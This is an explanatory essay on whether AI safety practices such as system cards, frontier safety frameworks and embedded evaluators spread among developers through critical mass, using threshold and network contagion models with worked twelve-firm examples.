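# Critical mass in the spread of safety practices among AI developers

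## What it means for a safety practice to spread among AI developers

In AI policy, a developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Of the few dozen developers in the world, most test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, and many publish what they found. Several of these safety practices began at one company or research group and appeared at others weeks or years later.

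Social scientists have modelled this kind of spread to explain riots, fashions and conventions. In these models, each person joins in once enough others have. If AI companies behave similarly, persuading a few to adopt a practice might be enough to bring in the rest. That would matter because the law covers only part of what developers do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

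### The companies

Frontier developers are those near the leading edge of capability, and there are roughly a dozen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade companies on safety, covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. The institute chose them based on their April 2026 rankings on Arena (a public leaderboard of AI models), their continued investment in new systems, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia should each have at least one company. The choice involved some judgement, as DeepSeek kept its place despite having no model in the top ten at the time. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also train large models, which brings the group to twelve.

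The best list of a wider group of developers is the signers of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that sixteen companies made at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Ten of the twenty signers are among the dozen companies just named. The others are Magic, Inflection and IBM in the United States, Cohere in Canada, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, 01.AI and Minimax in China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the other two of the dozen, never signed. Adding the ten other signers to the dozen makes twenty-two companies, and a generous count of smaller model-makers would bring the total closer to thirty.

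These populations are tiny by the standards of the models. One more rioter in a crowd of a thousand raises the share of rioters by only 0.1 percentage points, while one more adopter among twelve developers raises the share of adopters by about eight. The temperament of one chief executive can decide whether that developer adopts the practice.

### Four practices

A model card is a short document that states what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails. For major releases, companies issue a longer version called a system card, which can run to hundreds of pages.

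In red-teaming, testers try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer finds the faults before anyone else does. The testers may be employees or outsiders, and the harms they test for range from abusive language to help with building a weapon.

A frontier safety framework is a published policy that says which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. All twelve described safeguards for releasing a model, nine set capability thresholds that would call for stronger protection, and eight named conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Companies also revise their frameworks.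 METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Frameworks may therefore be quite different from one company to another, and from one version to another at the same company.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside testers have mostly examined models through an external interface before release, which reveals little about how a company uses and guards its models internally. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production. In AI, the practice began only in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks probing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

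### Pledging, publishing, carrying out

Adopting a safety practice can mean pledging to follow it, publishing a document about it, or carrying it out. The number of adopters depends heavily on which of these one counts, as shown by the Seoul pledge, whose signers agreed to publish a safety framework. The table shows the position of the nine companies in the index, based on evidence the Future of Life Institute gathered up to 3 June 2026.

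| Developer | Signed the pledge | Published a framework | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Substantially |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Substantially |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | In progress |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | In progress |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | In progress |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No framework to carry out |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No framework to carry out |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No framework to carry out |
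| DeepSeek | No | No | No framework to carry out |

Seven companies had signed, five had published a framework, and two had put most of theirs into operation. Two years after the summit, Mistral and Z.ai had signed but had no framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists Z.ai under its older name, Zhipu, includes two companies from the wider group that are hard to classify. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. Whether to count either as a publisher is a judgment call, and with so few companies it changes the total noticeably.

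The levels also don't always come in order, because a company can do some of the work without a document that says so. Alibaba Cloud had neither signed nor published, but the institute credited it with being more open than its peers about its models' misaligned tendencies.

The last column of the table is the weakest because the institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that their official statements were true. The frameworks themselves are also often too loose to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve of them, found commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. xAI could follow its published framework fully and still change very little, because the framework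 sets numerical thresholds but, according to the institute, no procedure connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

Sociologists use the term decoupling for cases where an organisation adopts a practice on paper but its day-to-day conduct stays much the same. The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977), who argued in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* that organisations adopt certain structures because they are expected to, and that doing so earns them support and legitimacy. When such a structure suits the work badly, enforcing it strictly would harm efficiency and dropping it would lose that legitimacy, so organisations keep the structure formally but let the work diverge from it. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. It is a concern with AI developers because the easiest adoptions to count, pledges and documents, are also the easiest to decouple.

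Embedded evaluators get a better view of what a developer does. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, a month after the company had promised it. METR published the first results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It stated its main conclusions freely but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative. A developer can also adopt embedded evaluation in name only. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the practice may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence decisions.

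### The vocabulary of spread

A company's threshold is the number or share of other companies that must have adopted a practice before it adopts too. A company with a threshold of zero adopts without waiting for others, while one with a threshold of three waits until three others have adopted. Critical mass is the smallest number of adopters needed for adoption to keep growing without further outside push. A cascade is the growth that follows, in which each adoption leads to the next. Whether a critical mass exists depends on the mix of companies' thresholds.

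The tipping point is the critical mass as a share of that population, so it depends on which companies are included. If three adopters were enough to lead the rest to adopt the practice, the tipping point would be 25 percent of the dozen frontier developers but 14 percent of the twenty-two companies in both groups. A percentage that researchers have measured in another setting therefore means little for AI until someone specifies which companies to include.

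Contagion is adoption that passes from one actor to another. In simple contagion, contact with one adopter can be enough, as with measles or a piece of news. Complex contagion needs reinforcement from two or more adopters. Practices that take little effort probably spread by simple contagion. For example, a developer's staff can read a single rival's system card and borrow its layout for the next release. Allowing outsiders on site is a more serious step, and a board may first want to see several competitors do it without being harmed.

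Developers can also adopt a practice together without copying one another, when a common cause such as a law, a summit deadline or an accident affects several of them at once. The Seoul summit is a likely example, since sixteen companies signed on one occasion because governments had asked them to. Some may have signed only because they expected their rivals to sign, but we can't tell that from the signatures alone.

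### Four routes to similarity

Political scientists had the same difficulty explaining why so many countries privatised industries, opened their financial markets and became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, set out four ways some countries' choices could have shaped others', all of which have counterparts among companies: learning, competition, emulation and coercion.

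Learning means that a developer adopts a practice because it has seen the practice work elsewhere. If red-teaming at one company catches an embarrassing fault before release, other companies have a reason to try it. Learning depends on visible results, but outsiders can't easily see a fault that never reached the public.

Competition for customers and staff can encourage developers to adopt a safety practice. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the one with a system card, and researchers who worry about safety may prefer an employer with a serious safety framework. But when a practice delays releases, competition can also discourage adoption, because a company that skips the practice may win the customers.

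*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted 2000) is the standard source on both coercion by governments and imitation under uncertainty. DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as their managers try to change them. Part of their answer was that organisations copy one another when goals are ambiguous and the technology is poorly understood. This describes AI safety fairly well. Nobody has a test that proves a model safe, so a manager who copies a respected competitor can at least defend the choice. Such copying requires no evidence that the practice works, and it may reproduce mostly the outward form. They also described a normative process, in which professionals with similar training bring similar ideas of good practice to different employers. Among AI developers, this process is difficult to separate from learning and imitation,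 because a person who changes jobs may bring both results and habits from the old employer.

Coercion comes from governments and others with power over a company. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. This route differs from the other three because a statute that binds every large developer can make companies alike without any of them influencing the others. Early adopters may still have influenced later ones indirectly, since several companies had published frameworks voluntarily before California required them, and legislators had those examples to draw on. But a company that adopts a practice because of a statute would do so however few of its rivals had gone first, so its decision doesn't depend on a threshold.

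### Telling contagion from a common cause

Simmons and colleagues took as their null hypothesis that each government had decided independently. To reject it, a researcher must show that domestic conditions alone cannot predict when governments adopt a policy, and must separate the effect of other governments' choices from that of shocks that affect every government. The shape of the adoption curve is not enough evidence of influence, because a common cause that reaches some actors sooner than others can also produce the S-shape usually associated with diffusion. Liberal policies followed this curve, with a few hesitant starts, a rapid rise and a levelling off.

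The case of embedded evaluators in autumn 2026 shows how hard the two explanations can be to separate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. But when OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, it presented them as fulfilling an accord with the White House, which Anthropic had also signed, and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI could have been following Anthropic, or both companies could have been responding to the government.

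Any claim about critical mass among developers therefore depends on whether one developer's adoption causes another's and, if so, whether there is a number of adopters beyond which the rest follow. The first can be true without the second, because companies can copy one another for a while and then stop, leaving holdouts whose thresholds have not been reached. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signers had published a framework by December 2025, and Mistral and Z.ai still had not done so six months later.

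## How threshold models produce a critical mass

Early adopters can bring in the rest of a group only if enough others are almost ready to follow, and the group's average enthusiasm doesn't show whether they are. The sociologist Mark Granovetter demonstrated this with an imaginary riot in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

### A crowd of one hundred

One hundred people are standing in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and the riot grows one person at a time until all hundred have joined.

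Granovetter then replaced the person with a threshold of 1 with someone with a threshold of 2. The first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join just one person, so the riot ends with one participant. A newspaper would probably describe the crowd that rioted as radicals and the crowd that watched as solid citizens, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Inferring companies' views from their actions requires the same caution. If one developer publishes a safety framework and no rival follows, the rivals may dislike the idea, or several may be waiting for a second company to move.

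A person's threshold in this model is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them. Rioters run a smaller risk of arrest in a larger crowd, and a developer that delays a release to test it loses less ground when its rivals delay theirs too. A threshold therefore doesn't measure conviction, since a company that believes strongly in a practice but would lose a lot by going first can have the same threshold as an indifferent company with little to lose.

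The model also assumes that each actor changes its mind only once as adoption grows. Granovetter's counterexample is a restaurant that diners avoid both when it is nearly empty and when it is so full that they would have to wait. A company that publishes system cards to stand out might likewise lose interest once all its rivals publish them, and adoption could then rise and fall without settling.

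### Where adoption comes to rest

Let F(x) be the share of actors whose threshold is at most x. If a share x has adopted so far, the share at the next step will be F(x), because x is enough for the actors counted in F(x). Granovetter wrote this as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share that has adopted by time t. If 60 percent of a crowd is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step will be the share with thresholds of 60 percent or less.

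Let F(x) be the share of actors willing to adopt when a share x has already adopted. Adoption stops changing where F(x) = x, which is where the graph of F meets the diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, more actors are willing than have adopted, so adoption grows. Where it is below, fewer are willing than have adopted, so adoption stops growing, and it shrinks if actors can withdraw.

If the curve crosses the diagonal from above, the crossing is a stable resting point, and adoption returns to it after a small disturbance. If the curve crosses from below, the crossing is the critical mass, and adoption falls if it is just below that level and grows if it is just above. Some groups have no critical mass, such as the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, where the curve stays above the diagonal until everyone has joined, so the instigator alone is enough to bring in everyone else.

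Granovetter also modeled a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are close together, only a handful of people riot. As Granovetter widened the spread while keeping the average at 25, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A wider spread puts more people at very low thresholds, which raises the lower end of the curve. At the jump, the low resting point and the critical mass meet and disappear, so adoption no longer stops at a low level. An event that divided AI companies more sharply over a practice could therefore start a cascade even if it made them no more willing, on average, to adopt it.

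### Twelve developers

Suppose twelve frontier developers are deciding whether to host embedded evaluators, and their thresholds are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The two developers with a threshold of 0 adopt on their own. All the others need at least three adopters, so adoption stops at two.

Now suppose that a large customer persuades one of the threshold-3 developers to adopt anyway. With three adopters, the other two threshold-3 developers follow, which makes five. That is enough for the developers with thresholds of 4 and 5 to adopt, and the count rises to seven, nine, eleven and then twelve. The customer can stop pressing after the first round, because the developer it persuaded can now see four other adopters and would stay without pressure.

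The critical mass here is three. Raising the thresholds of 4 and 5 to 6, with the other ten unchanged, shows how fragile the cascade is. The table shows how many developers are willing to adopt at each level of adoption, before and after this change. Adoption stops changing at any level where the number willing equals the number that have adopted.

| Adopters so far | Willing, original thresholds | Willing, two thresholds raised |
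|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |

With the raised thresholds, the same push takes adoption from three developers to five, where it stops because the next developers are waiting for six adopters. A further push to six would then lead to eight, ten and twelve. An observer who saw only this stall might conclude that the other seven developers opposed the practice, even though three of them needed just one more adopter.

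Three out of twelve is 25 percent, but that figure depends entirely on the thresholds chosen for the example. If two of the three threshold-3 developers had thresholds of 4, the critical mass would be four and the tipping point would be 33 percent. Experiments on people have also produced figures near 25 percent, but the match with this example is a coincidence.

Models with other rules may have no fixed tipping point. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated a committed minority that moves around a network while everyone else copies the local majority. In many of their set-ups the minority always won eventually, so they measured how long it took instead. They present the model as a way to study mechanisms, not as a forecast for any particular society.

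Reaching a critical mass doesn't guarantee that everyone adopts. With the bell-shaped thresholds that modellers usually assume, Granovetter's model tends to predict that either almost nobody joins or everybody does. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, considered this unrealistic and divided the population into actors who certainly adopt, actors who never do, and actors who respond to others. If the two developers with the highest thresholds in the example refused to adopt whatever their rivals did, the original cascade would grow from three adopters to five, seven, nine and ten, then stop.

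### Who goes first

A safety practice can be worth having for everyone and still be unattractive to adopt alone. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), gives the example of professional hockey players, who went without helmets even after one of them, Teddy Green, suffered a serious brain injury from a stick. One player told *Newsweek* that going without one was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Another, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing one whatever people thought, but Schelling pointed out that television viewers in Boston could see that he still didn't.

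A threshold model can have two stable outcomes, one where nobody adopts a practice and a better one where everybody does. No one gains by adopting alone, but once enough people have adopted, the rest follow willingly, without enforcement. Schelling contrasted this with the many-person prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not adopting, however many others adopt. A group in that dilemma has no critical mass to reach and needs an enforceable agreement. Which of the two describes a costly safety practice depends on the payoffs, which models of AI races try to specify.

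Schelling also found that a third option can help a group move from one resting point to the other. A weaker version of a practice can raise participation until the full version becomes attractive, provided the weaker version is worth adopting when few others have acted and benefits others as much as the full version does. Signing a pledge might work this way for AI developers, but it would have to give rivals some of the reassurance that carrying out the practice gives them, which a pledge decoupled from practice does not.

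*A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) uses "critical mass" for the people who make the first contributions, a small group with unusually strong interests or large resources. Its main example is a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is about to close, which would cost each owner $20,000. A $100,000 legal campaign would certainly save the school. If all the owners are alike and early donations barely improve the odds, nobody gains by donating first and the campaign never starts. But if a builder is about to sell fifty of the homes, the closure would cost the builder $1 million, so the builder would profit by paying for the whole campaign.

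Differences between members therefore help a group get started. Once someone has done the initial work, each further contribution achieves more, and people with less at stake find it worthwhile to join. Some safety practices probably follow this pattern. Anthropic had to work out which capabilities to test for when it wrote the first frontier safety framework in 2023, and later companies could start from a published text.

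For other practices, each new adopter may make the remaining companies less willing to adopt. In a middle-class district, the first call to city hall about a pothole improves the odds of a repair more than any later call, so each call gives the neighbours less reason to make their own. Similarly, once one AI company has published a good test for dangerous biological knowledge, its rivals can use it without developing and publishing their own. A model in which willingness only rises with adoption gives the wrong answer for such contributions.

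Oliver and colleagues thought that agreements matter most when early contributions achieve little. In one of their calculations, an owner with $10,000 to give would give it alone only if the owner had about $641,000 at stake. If owners with $100,000 between them agree that either everyone pays or everyone gets their money back, a stake of just over $10,000 is enough. The equivalent among AI developers is a conditional commitment, a promise that holds only if rivals do the same. All the members of such an agreement join in at once, so to an outsider this looks much like the effect of a common cause.

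### Bandwagons among firms

Companies also have reasons to follow one another that have little to do with shared costs. In *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons*, Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993) modelled how, as more organisations adopt an innovation, the rest fear looking abnormal and fear falling behind if it turns out to be profitable. The documentation for DISim, a program that simulates later versions of this model, gives the original formula as B = I + (A × P), where B is a company's overall assessment of the innovation, I is its own estimate of the innovation's profitability, P is the share of companies that have adopted it, and A is the weight the company gives to that share. A is larger when the returns are more ambiguous.

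The formula shows where a threshold could come from. Suppose a company adopts a practice once B reaches zero, and its own estimate is −2 because it expects the practice to cost more than it earns. If A is 8, the company adopts once 25 percent of the other companies have. If A is 4, it waits until 50 percent have, and if A is 1, it never adopts. Ambiguity therefore lowers the thresholds of sceptical companies.

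The returns on AI safety practices are highly ambiguous, which should make bandwagons easy to start. Better evidence would weaken these bandwagons, for useful practices as well as useless ones. Each developer estimates a practice's effect on its own profit, so if it became clear that a practice protected the public but reduced the developer's profit, fewer developers might adopt it after their rivals did.

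Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, then added reputation and news of results. The distribution of reputations affected the size of the bandwagon when ambiguity about the innovation's value was moderate. This is plausible, since a company sure of its own estimate has no need to look at others, while one with no idea may follow anybody. Bandwagons also formed when potential adopters heard that the innovation had been unprofitable for others. If AI companies behave like the simulated ones, wide adoption of a safety practice is weak evidence that it works.

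### Chance and size in a small population

Granovetter calculated how chance would affect crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 percent was equally common. About 37 percent of crowds would contain no instigator, and another 14 percent would contain one instigator but nobody willing to join a lone rioter. Just over half would therefore end with one rioter or none, even though every crowd came from the same population.

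The same calculation for twelve companies, with thresholds drawn at random from 0 to 11, gives a 49 percent chance that adoption stalls at zero or one company and about a 20 percent chance that it reaches all twelve. A researcher with data on hundreds of crowds could average out this random variation, but there is only one group of frontier developers. A merger or a new chief executive can open or close the gap in thresholds that determines whether a cascade continues.

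People also don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let each member of a simulated crowd sometimes join early or hold back by mistake. A little randomness made the outcome easier to predict, because an occasional early joiner kept the cascade going where there was a gap in the thresholds. The effect was much stronger in larger groups. A group of twelve companies has few chances for such a mistake, so a stall among them could last a long time.

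Influence is also unequal. Granovetter allowed for this by counting friends twice, and Schelling noted that someone who both exerts and feels twice the usual influence can count as two people. In the original example of twelve developers, suppose one of the two initial adopters is the market leader and the others count it as two companies. The threshold-3 developers then count three adopters and join without any outside push, and the number of companies goes from two to five, eight, eleven and twelve. The identity of the first adopters can therefore matter more than their number. Influence also depends on the ties between companies, which this simple model leaves out by assuming that every company watches all the others equally.

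The effect of group size on critical mass depends on whether companies respond to the number of adopters or to their share of the group. Schelling compared whalers who want a lighthouse with whalers who want to limit their catch. The lighthouse needs enough contributors to cover its cost, however many other ships use the light. A catch limit fails if enough ships outside it keep hunting, so its success depends on how many stay out. If a group of AI companies grows from twelve to twenty-two, a critical mass of three stays at three if they respond to numbers but rises to six if they respond to shares.

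A small group may also have too few members to reach a critical mass. If a shared testing laboratory needed fifteen paying companies to be worthwhile, twelve developers could never support one. Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that larger groups act together less often, as sociologists have often assumed, when the cost of a shared benefit rises with the number who enjoy it. When the cost hardly changes, larger groups act more often, because they have more resources and are more likely to include a few highly interested and well-resourced members. A published testing method costs about the same whether ten companies use it or thirty, so the small number of AI developers is a disadvantage here.

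### Reading thresholds after the event

In practice nobody knows a company's threshold before it acts. Granovetter suggested inferring thresholds from the order of adoption, so that an actor who adopts after three others gets a threshold of 3, but called the procedure tautological. If twelve companies adopt one at a time, the first gets a threshold of 0, the next a threshold of 1, and so on up to 11, and the model then reproduces the order perfectly. The method fits any order, including one that results from companies drawing lots or obeying laws that took effect on different dates.

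A threshold model can fit companies that don't adopt just as easily. Mistral and Z.ai may not have published a framework because their thresholds were higher than the number of companies that had, or because they never would, however many others did. Another adopter could help persuade them only if the first explanation is right, but the record is consistent with both.

The order of adoption can be misleading even when companies do influence one another. A developer might decide to publish a framework after two rivals have published theirs, then spend nine months writing it while four more companies publish. Its threshold would appear to be 6 when it was actually 2. Thresholds can also change, as Granovetter acknowledged, when something alters the costs and benefits of joining. In the example of twelve companies, an accident that lowered one threshold from 3 to 2 would set off the whole cascade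 without anyone having to persuade a company. Both the accident and the contagion would be causes, but a researcher who can adjust thresholds after every event can make the model fit any history.

Granovetter said that the threshold model in effect fails if nearly all thresholds are at 0 or 100 percent, because behaviour then hardly depends on what others do. For example, when people open their umbrellas at the start of a shower, most are responding to the rain and not to one another. Similarly, when a statute binds every large developer, they are mostly responding to the statute. To find out whether thresholds lie between those extremes, researchers have to estimate them from something other than the adoptions they want to explain.

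David Dozier tried this in a 1977 dissertation that Granovetter describes. He had data from 23 Korean villages on the month in which each woman first used family planning, if she did, between 1964 and 1973. He worked out how women's characteristics related to their thresholds in 18 villages, then used this to predict adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted worse than standard methods. When they explained more than half, it predicted far better, and many predictions were almost perfect. Granovetter warned, however, that the predictions were not quite forecasts, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before adoption began.

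In *Empirically Validating the Threshold Distribution Assumption in Complex Contagion*, Hao (2020) found that researchers had almost always assumed a distribution of thresholds without measuring it. The few exceptions were mostly surveys, such as one that asked 247 people what percentage of their community would have to recycle glass before they would too. Hao doubted that people know their own thresholds and instead estimated them from recorded behaviour in four datasets. None of the four distributions had the shape that modellers usually assume.

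To test predictions about AI developers, researchers would have to fix the list of companies and the level of adoption in advance, so that nobody could later switch from counting published frameworks to counting pledges. They would then estimate each company's threshold from facts known beforehand, such as its size, its home country and how early it adopted model cards and red-teaming, and forecast which companies would adopt a newer practice and in what order. They would need to compare that forecast with one based only on laws, summits and incidents. With twelve companies, a formula with three or four characteristics can fit past adoptions by luck, so the comparison should use practices that did not inform the threshold estimates.

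## Simple and complex contagion, and the ties between AI developers

In Granovetter's imaginary riot, everyone in the square can see everyone else. Most people and organisations watch only a few others, and the pattern of those ties affects how far a practice spreads. A pattern that carries news quickly can completely stop a burdensome practice from spreading.

### Long ties and wide bridges

A long tie links two actors who have no contacts in common and would otherwise be far apart in the network. In 1973, Granovetter argued that such ties, usually between casual acquaintances, carry news further than close friendships do. A person's close friends tend to know one another and hear the same things, while an acquaintance in another town may know of a job that none of them has heard about.

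Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, accepted this for news and disease but argued that it can fail for behaviour that is costly, risky or controversial. People often adopt such behaviour only after seeing several others do so, which makes the contagion complex. Adoption then depends on how many different adopters someone meets, regardless of how often they meet each one. If each contact with an adopter has a 10 percent chance of passing on a simple contagion, ten contacts with the same adopter give about a 65 percent chance. But if a company will host embedded evaluators only after seeing two rivals do so, hearing about one rival ten times won't be enough.

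They gave four reasons why people might need several adopters, and three of them apply readily to companies. Joining may have fewer drawbacks or achieve more once others have joined. An unproven practice is easier to believe in when several others use it, and it also looks more legitimate. The fourth reason, the excitement that spreads through a crowd, probably matters less in company decisions. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018), which reviews the following decade of research, describes corporate boards that wait to adopt a new management practice until several peer companies have done so, because they fear for their reputation.

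One long tie can carry a simple contagion into a new part of the network, but it can't carry a complex one, because the actor at the far end sees only one adopter. A complex contagion needs a wide bridge, where width is the number of ties that connect one neighbourhood of the network to the next. When each actor needs to see two adopters, the bridge needs three ties. Two of them link the first member of the new neighbourhood to two adopters. Once that member adopts, the second member needs only one more adopter, which the third tie provides. If each actor needs *a* adopters, the bridge needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, which is six for a threshold of three and ten for a threshold of four.

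### Twelve firms in a ring

Suppose twelve firms stand in a ring, numbered like the hours on a clock, and each watches the two nearest firms on each side. Firm 1 watches firms 11, 12, 2 and 3. Each firm adopts a practice once two of the four firms it watches have adopted it.

If firms 1 and 2 adopt first, firms 3 and 12 each watch both of them and adopt in the next round. Firms 4 and 11 follow, then 5 and 10, then 6 and 9, and finally 7 and 8. If the first two adopters are firms 1 and 7, on opposite sides of the ring, no firm watches both of them and adoption stays at two. The practice spreads to the whole ring when the first two adopters are up to four places apart, and to no other firm when they are five or six places apart.

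When one adopter is enough to persuade a firm, a practice spreads faster if the first adopters are far apart. Firms 1 and 7 each start a separate spread and together convert the ring in two rounds, while firms 1 and 2 take three because they share some neighbours.

Long ties can also block a practice that would otherwise have spread. Suppose firms 1 and 2 again adopt first, but firms 4 and 5 stop watching each other, and so do firms 9 and 10. Firms 4 and 10 now watch each other instead, as do firms 5 and 9. Every firm still has four ties, but two long ties have replaced two short ones. With a threshold of two, adoption now stops at seven firms, because none of the other five sees more than one adopter.

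| Network | First adopters | Threshold of one | Threshold of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 and 2 | All twelve in three rounds | All twelve in five rounds |
| Ring | 1 and 7 | All twelve in two rounds | Stays at two |
| Ring with two long ties | 1 and 2 | All twelve in three rounds | Stops at seven |

The ring is fragile because its bridges are exactly three ties wide, so losing one tie blocks the spread in that direction. On a much larger ring where everyone has ten ties, the bridges are fifteen wide, and long ties can replace many short ones before a complex contagion stops.

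Centola and Macy found a similar pattern in simulations of 40,000 actors with eight neighbours each. With a threshold of one, replacing short ties with random ones only sped up adoption. With a threshold of two, a moderate number of random ties helped, but once about 10 percent of ties were random, adoption almost never spread beyond 1 percent of the population. With a threshold of three, adoption stalled in this way once about 3 percent of ties were random. Wide bridges were still needed when a few prestigious actors could each convert all their neighbours single-handedly, because those converts still had to persuade the next neighbourhood.

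### When firms sometimes adopt early

These results depend on fairly strict thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) kept the threshold of two but gave actors with a single adopting neighbour a small chance of adopting anyway. Long ties then sped up complex contagion too. In the proof, occasional early adoptions lengthen a run of adopters along a ring until two long ties from that run reach the same distant actor. That actor now has two adopting neighbours, so it adopts and starts a new run elsewhere on the ring.

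A little randomness can make a large difference among the twelve firms. When firms 1 and 7 are the only adopters, eight of the other ten firms watch exactly one of those two. If each of the eight has a 10 percent chance of adopting in a given round, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one does so in the first round, and adoption by any one of the eight is enough to convert the rest.

Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on real social networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from American colleges. They gave people with one adopting neighbour a 5 percent chance of adopting. Randomly rewiring a tenth of the ties shortened the average time to reach 90 percent of the network in all five datasets. The result requires adoption to last, because if adopters often drop the practice, the run of adopters breaks up before it gets long enough. This is a concern with AI developers,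 who can revise or abandon a voluntary commitment.

Sassine and Rahmandad came to a similar view in *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?* (*Organization Science*), and also considered how long actors stay interested. They found that clustered networks, in which an actor's contacts also know one another, help diffusion mainly when repetition matters and actors lose interest quickly. A system card stays online for years, so a company that ignores the first one it sees has time to come across others. Interest in a pledge that companies sign at a summit may fade sooner.

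The newest of these replies, *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024), describes a trade-off between reach and reinforcement. Random ties bring a practice to more actors, while clustered ties show each actor more adopters. The study varied the chance that an actor adopts after seeing only a few adopters and the chance that it adopts after seeing enough of them. Under the conditions that favoured clustering most, clustered networks beat random ones by a margin of 5 percent in only 22 percent of the combinations. The advantage shrank as actors had more neighbours.

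Centola and Macy's warning about long ties therefore holds for actors who almost never adopt a practice before their threshold is reached and almost always adopt it afterward. Some boards may behave like that, especially when a practice carries legal risk. But among a dozen companies with different leaders, at least one will probably adopt before its threshold is reached.

### Pressure from a whole group

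A network model with only pairwise ties leaves out meetings, where several adopters can press the same holdout at once. *Simplicial models of social contagion* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2018) includes this group pressure and sets its strength separately from that of pairwise influence. When two members of a group of three have adopted a practice, each can persuade the third separately, and they can also do it together. Adopters in the model can later drop the practice.

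If everyone has about the same number of contacts, adoption holds steady at a share *x* when (1 − *x*)(*s* + *gx*) = 1. Here *s* is the strength of influence between pairs and *g* is the strength of group pressure, both relative to how quickly adopters drop out. With *s* at 0.8 and no group pressure, the practice dies out from any starting point. With the same *s* and *g* at 2.5, it dies out if it starts below about 15 percent, but from any higher starting point it moves towards about 53 percent. Group pressure can create a critical mass even though nobody in the model waits for a set share of the whole population to adopt.

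A related model, from *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), covers conventions, such as which of two names to use for something. One committed person overturned the convention of a simulated school of 327 people when the others were slow to give up either name. Very small and very large groups helped the committed minority more than medium-sized ones did.

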